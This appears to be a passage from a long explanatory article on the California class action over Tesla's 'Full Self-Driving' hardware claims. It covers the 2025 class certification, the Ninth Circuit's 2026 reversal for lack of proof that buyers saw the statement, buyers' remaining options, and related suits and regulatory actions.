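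A plaintiff needs a damages method that works for the whole class and measures only the harm he is suing over. California courts normally award the difference between what the buyer paid and the value of what he got. LoSavio argues that Tesla delivered no feature it could honestly sell as safe, reliable self-driving, so FSD was worth nothing and every buyer should get its full price back.

Lin held that whether FSD was worthless would have the same answer for everyone, because it depends on whether the sensors were adequate, but she did not decide the answer. This approach is risky for LoSavio because FSD owners can use Summon, automatic parking and the steering features for city streets, and a jury might think these are worth something even in a car that never drives itself. The court would then need another way to price them. The plaintiffs in *Lytle* had planned a conjoint survey, in which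 consumers choose between versions of a product with different features and prices, so that an economist can estimate how much a particular claim adds to the price.

The Ninth Circuit let the *Lytle* plaintiffs rely on that survey before anyone had conducted it, but warned that "merely gesturing at a model" would not be enough. In *Noohi v. Johnson & Johnson*, decided in July 2025, three weeks before Lin's order, the court extended that ruling by accepting a model that was "not yet fully developed", according to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Affirms Class Certification Based on Unexecuted Damages Model* (2025).

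### Time limits and LoSavio's fitness to represent the others

Thousands of class members had, like LoSavio, waited years to sue. Tesla argued that the court would have to ask each of them when they had realized that the car would not drive itself. Lin disagreed, because both of LoSavio's arguments for overcoming the time limits depended mainly on what Tesla had told everyone. Her example was the notice about regulatory approval, which Tesla had cited to show that buyers had been warned. The notice was on the Autopilot page throughout, so if it led buyers to blame regulators for the delay, it did so for all of them. LoSavio could therefore use it to explain why they had waited to sue.

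Some buyers surely followed the news closely enough to have become suspicious by 2018 or 2019. Lin allowed Tesla to raise such individual defences when the court works out who should receive what. This keeps the class together but could require many hearings after a verdict.

Tesla also argued that LoSavio was not typical, because his "idiosyncratic diligence" might let him overcome the time limit where others could not. Lin noted that most of the class faced the same defence. She appointed LoSavio to represent the classes, with three law firms as their counsel: Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy; Casey Gerry Francavilla Blatt; and Bottini & Bottini.

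### The three classes

Lin certified two classes seeking damages and one seeking an injunction. Members of the damages classes must have bought or leased a car directly from Tesla and paid separately for FSD, either outright or by subscription. They must also have bought or leased the car in California or live there now.

| Class | Who belongs | When they paid for FSD |
|---|---|---|
| California Pre-Arbitration Class | Buyers from before Tesla's arbitration clause | October 20, 2016, through May 19, 2017 |
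| California Arbitration Opt-Out Class | Buyers who opted out of the clause | May 19, 2017, to July 31, 2024 |
| Injunction class | Members of either damages class who have stated that they would like to buy or subscribe to FSD in future but cannot rely on its advertising | Same dates as their damages class |

LoSavio had asked for a class period from January 1, 2016, to the present. Lin limited it to the time when the Hardware Statement was on the Autopilot page.

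Four hypothetical Californians who bought new Teslas with FSD illustrate the class definitions. The first paid in January 2017 and belongs to the Pre-Arbitration Class. The second paid in June 2020, sent Tesla a letter opting out of arbitration within 30 days, and belongs to the Opt-Out Class. The third bought the same car in the same month after reading the same web page but sent no letter, so he is outside the classes and has to go to arbitration or small claims court. The fourth paid in September 2024, after Tesla had removed the statement from the Autopilot page, so he is outside the classes even if he opted out of arbitration.

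Buyers in the damages classes could also belong to the injunction class if they have said they would like to buy FSD again. LoSavio had wanted the injunction class to include everyone in the damages classes, but Lin reasoned that people who would never buy FSD again would gain nothing from an order about future advertising. Tesla objected that membership now depended on a buyer's state of mind. Lin replied, following most district courts in the Ninth Circuit, that a court need not be able to readily identify the members of an injunction class.

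The injunction LoSavio wants would stop Tesla from saying that its cars have the hardware for full self-driving until the cars can drive themselves. Tesla suggested that he had not shown it was still making the claim. Lin answered that stopping the conduct ends such a case only if it is clear that the conduct will not resume, and that Tesla had not ruled out that it or Musk would make the claim again.

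The public version of the order does not show the size of the classes. FindLaw's *In re: Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation*, a copy dated September 3, 2025, includes figures from Tesla's own data of at least 3,595 people in the Pre-Arbitration Class and at least 212 in the Opt-Out Class. It also lists prices for Tesla's packages ranging from $3,000 to $15,000. The court's figures add up to about 3,800 people, though the Miami Herald, drawing on *The Wall Street Journal*, put the group at 3,000.

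In 2022, Matsko and Battiato had each expected hundreds of thousands of members. The certified classes are much smaller, probably mostly because of the arbitration clause. The Opt-Out Class covers more than seven years of sales but has only 212 known members, while the Pre-Arbitration Class covers seven months and has about 17 times as many. If everyone in the larger class paid the launch price of $3,000 for FSD, full refunds would total about $10.8 million, or $28.8 million if the court also counted $5,000 each for EAP.

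## The 2026 appeals ruling against the classes, and the other buyer suits

Tesla had no automatic right to appeal Lin's order, because the order did not end the case. But a federal appeals court may choose to review a class certification early, and the Ninth Circuit agreed to hear this one as No. 25-7927. Proceedings before Lin stopped on January 5, 2026. The deciding question in the appeal was whether LoSavio had shown that the class members saw the Hardware Statement.

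### The arguments on appeal

Tesla filed its opening brief in March. *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify Self-Driving False Ad Class* (Chiem, 2026) reported that Tesla argued there was no proof that all class members had seen the same statement on its website. Tesla's strongest support was Lin's own concession that buyers could order FSD without opening the Autopilot page.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation with about 300,000 direct members, supported Tesla on March 19 with a brief attached to its *Motion of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The Chamber argued that a buyer who never saw a false statement could not win damages for it in an individual suit, so he should not win them as part of a class. It described a customer who orders FSD because of what he learns in a Tesla store, perhaps attracted by "its many current functions and immediate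 benefits". Nobody could separate such customers from the rest, it said, without asking each what he had seen. The Chamber therefore wanted courts to infer exposure only where buyers "inevitably encountered" the statement.

One of the cases it cited, *Sevidal v. Target* (2010), is similar to Tesla's. Target's website had wrongly listed some imported clothes as made in the United States, but shoppers saw this only if they clicked for more information, and most did not. A California appeals court refused to allow a class. LoSavio could answer that few people research where a shirt was made, whereas buyers have a reason to read about a package costing thousands of dollars before they buy it. But Target had records of how many buyers clicked, and neither side in Tesla's case had a comparable figure for FSD buyers.

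The Chamber also argued more broadly that a damages class may not contain substantial numbers of uninjured people. This argument was weaker, because in *Olean v. Bumble Bee* (2022) a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit had refused to adopt a rule barring every class with more than a few uninjured members. The US Supreme Court later took up the question in *Labcorp v. Davis*, but dismissed the case in June 2025 without answering it.

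LoSavio's side replied on April 13 that the evidence supported "an inference of class exposure", according to Mealey's *Tesla Driver Defends Class Certification Based On Unfair ‘Self-Driving’ Claims* (2026). The plaintiffs also called Tesla's advertising pervasive, Chiem (2026) reported in *Tesla Drivers Urge 9th Circ. To Preserve False Ad Class*. Their strongest point was Lin's comparison with labels. If a court can infer that people who bought a bottle of pills saw its label, it is odd to reject a similar inference for a $10,000 option that Tesla explained mainly on one web page. But LoSavio was asking the judges to accept a guess about buyers' behavior that he could have tested. A survey of FSD buyers would have been imperfect so many years later, but it would have given the court an estimate of how many had seen the claims.

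Tesla repeated its objection before the Ninth Circuit judges on a Monday in late summer, probably August 31, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*.

### The ruling of October 16

Judges Ronald Gould, Jay Bybee and Daniel Bress sided with Tesla. Claims Journal reported that they found too many individual questions about what buyers had seen before paying, and held that the plaintiffs could not show that all class members had been exposed to the statement. According to *Tesla Just Won in Court* (Ehsan, 2026), the decisive fact was that buyers could complete a purchase without visiting the Autopilot page.

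That fact explains why the reasoning about labels did not carry over. Every customer has the label in front of them, so the court can treat them all as having received the same message and ask whether a reasonable person would have cared about it. Buyers can skip a web page, so the court first has to determine, buyer by buyer, who opened it. The high price of FSD makes it more likely that any given buyer opened the page, but it does not show that all of them did.

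It is less clear how much proof would have satisfied the judges. Lin had found that "almost all" buyers would have read Tesla's description. If the panel required proof that every class member saw the statement, its test is hard to reconcile with *Olean*. More probably, the judges would have accepted a few exceptions but thought LoSavio had not proved that nearly all buyers saw it. On that reading the ruling is sound, because his argument depended on what careful shoppers usually do.

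The ruling also eliminated the injunction class, although the predominance requirement does not apply to such classes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) summarized the decision as holding that the failure to show exposure defeated predominance, which by itself rules out only the two damages classes. The injunction class was probably eliminated because Lin had limited it to members of the damages classes who wanted to buy FSD again, so it had no members once those classes were gone.

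Accounts of the ruling also differ on whether the panel "vacated" the certification (the Chamber's word) or "reversed" it (Ehsan's). Either way, the classes no longer exist and the case goes back to Lin. The judges did not decide whether the cars had the necessary hardware. LoSavio can still pursue his own claims, and Ehsan notes that the plaintiffs may propose a narrower class of buyers who can show they saw the statement. Tesla's November 2016 newsletter is one possible starting point. If the company kept the mailing list, it could show who received the hardware claim by email, though not who read it. Such a class would cover only a fraction of the roughly 3,800 buyers Lin had grouped together.

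The decision is an unpublished memorandum. The Ninth Circuit labels such rulings "not precedent except as provided by Ninth Circuit Rule 36-3" in a standard footnote, as it did in a class action against Ford in February 2026. The exceptions mainly concern later stages of the same dispute. Lin must therefore follow the ruling in LoSavio's case, but judges in other cases need not. Lawyers may still cite it, and Ehsan expects its reasoning to weaken other suits over web pages that buyers had to seek out.

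### The request for a rehearing

The plaintiffs' lawyers said that the panel "did not fully appreciate the unique circumstances here". By the end of October they had asked the full Ninth Circuit to clarify the standard for certifying class actions over deceptive advertising, Law360 reported. The petition still appeared to be pending in early December 2026. The case does not formally return to Lin until the court resolves the petition.

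A rehearing is unlikely. A majority of the court's active judges must vote for one, and eleven judges then normally hear the case. Most petitions never reach a vote. In *Drake v. Bayer Healthcare* (2026), another Ninth Circuit consumer class action, one of the three panel judges wanted to grant the losing company's petition, but no judge on the full court asked for a vote, and the petition failed that June.

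The ruling is also unpublished, which makes a rehearing harder for LoSavio's lawyers to win. The full court rehears cases chiefly to keep its precedents consistent or to settle exceptionally important questions, and a memorandum that binds only the parties has little effect on either. The plaintiffs' best answer is that sellers now explain expensive products mostly on their own websites, and that the published decisions on labels and cigarette campaigns don't show trial judges how to treat those websites.

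### What a former class member can do

Each buyer still has whatever claim he had before but now has to bring it himself, and a lawyer would usually cost more than he could recover. He could go without a lawyer in California's small claims courts, which hear individuals' cases worth up to $12,500, a limit that covers most of the prices Tesla has charged for FSD. In an ordinary court, a buyer who wins under the Consumer Legal Remedies Act (CLRA) can make the seller pay his legal fees. Proof is a harder problem than legal fees, because LoSavio has an engineer to testify that the sensors are inadequate, while a buyer alone in small claims court would probably have to rely on what Tesla and Musk have admitted.

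He would also have to sue in time. In *American Pipe v. Utah* (1974), the US Supreme Court held that a class action pauses the time limit for everyone in the proposed class until a court refuses to certify it. Without that pause, thousands of people would have to file their own suits in case certification was denied. The Court limited the rule in *China Agritech v. Resh* (2018), holding that the pause protects a former class member who sues alone, but not one who tries to start another class action after the original time limit has run out.

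A buyer who, like LoSavio, discovered the alleged deception in April 2022 and had three years to sue for fraud had used about five months of that time when the first suits paused the filing period in September. If the period resumed on October 16, 2026, he has until about May 2029. But if a court accepts Tesla's argument that buyers should have discovered the alleged deception in December 2017, his time ran out before anyone filed the class action, which cannot revive his claim. Buyers who had only Enhanced Autopilot (EAP) have less time than the FSD buyers because Lin left them out of the classes in August 2025, when their filing period probably resumed.

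These dates are optimistic, because *American Pipe* is a federal rule and the claims arise under California law. In *Jolly v. Eli Lilly* (1988), the California Supreme Court refused to pause the filing deadline for a woman suing over injuries from a drug, partly because such claims vary too much from person to person for plaintiffs to reasonably expect a class to be certified. Tesla could argue the same about FSD buyers. The buyers would answer that consumer cases are far better suited to class treatment than drug injury cases, and that a federal judge had certified this class. The buyers have the better argument, but a court might disagree, so anyone with a claim worth pursuing would be unwise to wait until 2029 to file.

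### Waller and the Hardware 3 admissions

Another buyer, David Waller of Frankfort, Kentucky, had already sued in the same federal court. He ordered a 2020 Model S on Tesla's website in June 2020, paying $81,790 for the car and another $7,000 for FSD, and opted out of arbitration a week later. The firm Migliaccio & Rathod filed his *Class Action Complaint* (2026) on June 4. He seeks to represent a nationwide class and a separate group of Kentucky buyers.

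Waller has evidence that LoSavio lacked when he sued. When an investor asked about Hardware 3 (HW3) on an earnings call in January 2025, Musk said Tesla would have to upgrade the computers of customers who had bought FSD. He called the job "painful and difficult" and said he was rather glad that not many people had bought the package. In April 2026 he said that "Hardware 3 simply does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD." He said the cars would need new cameras as well as new computers, and that Tesla would have to set up small factories in major cities because its service centers were too slow. Waller says Tesla has not made any of the promised upgrades.

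These statements are close to an admission that the Hardware Statement was untrue for cars with HW3. They support the claims under California's consumer statutes more than the fraud claims, because Musk could have believed the Hardware Statement in 2016 or 2020, although he had abandoned it by 2026. Tesla can still argue that a free upgrade would fully compensate buyers. The longer the upgrade takes, the weaker that defence becomes, especially against people who have since sold their cars.

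The admissions may also help Waller with the time limit for suing. He sued almost six years after buying, and *China Agritech* prevents him from relying on LoSavio's suit to extend the deadline for a new class action. He can argue instead that buyers had no firm reason to doubt the hardware until Musk conceded the point in January 2025, seventeen months before the complaint. Tesla will presumably reply that LoSavio discovered the problem in 2022.

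Waller's proposed class is very broad, covering purchasers of cars with every generation of equipment from Hardware 1 to HW3, which he puts at hundreds of thousands of people. Yet by his own account, Tesla's campaign about self-driving hardware was under way by October 2016, when it launched Hardware 2, so it is unclear what Tesla promised the owners of Hardware 1. The arbitration clause would presumably exclude most later buyers, as it did in LoSavio's case. *Mazza*, the case about Honda's braking system, is a further obstacle to a nationwide class, because the Ninth Circuit also held that California's consumer laws could not cover buyers in other states whose laws were materially different. Waller stresses that Tesla built his car in California and was based there when he bought it, but much of Honda's advertising work was also done in California.

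Waller also shares LoSavio's problem of showing that other buyers saw the statements he relied on. He lists more than a dozen news articles from the spring of 2020, mostly from the website Electrek, about robotaxis, traffic lights and coming price rises. The list makes his own claim more believable, but few other buyers will have read the same articles. The page where he ordered the car is more promising for a class, because it offered "Full Self-Driving Capability" as an option, and anyone who added the package online had to see that name. Lin limited LoSavio to two specific statements, so a class based on the name would need a ruling that the name itself could mislead.

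### Regulators, investors and a suit in Australia

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) reached that conclusion in December 2025, when it adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla had marketed its cars deceptively under the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The DMV instead gave Tesla time to correct its marketing, and in February 2026 it announced that it would not suspend the licenses because Tesla had stopped using the word "Autopilot" to market its cars in California. By then Tesla was selling Full Self-Driving Capability as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In October, Tesla dropped the "self-driving" branding in Europe under pressure from regulators there, according to a headline in Claims Journal. The DMV case brought buyers no refunds. A regulator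 does not have to show which customers saw an advertisement, the point on which LoSavio's classes failed.

In December 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit by Tesla investors over the company's statements about autonomous driving, and the panel later refused to rehear the case, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Won’t Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026).

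In Australia, the law firm JGA Saddler filed a class action in the Federal Court in February 2025 for buyers of the Model 3 and Model Y. It covers sudden braking, battery range and Tesla's claim that the cars had the hardware for full self-driving. Australian federal procedure has no certification stage, so the buyers do not have to prove at the outset that they all read the same web page. Seven or more people can start a class action if their claims are related and share a substantial common issue, and everyone in the defined group is included unless they opt out. Tesla can still ask the judge to stop the case from continuing as a class action.
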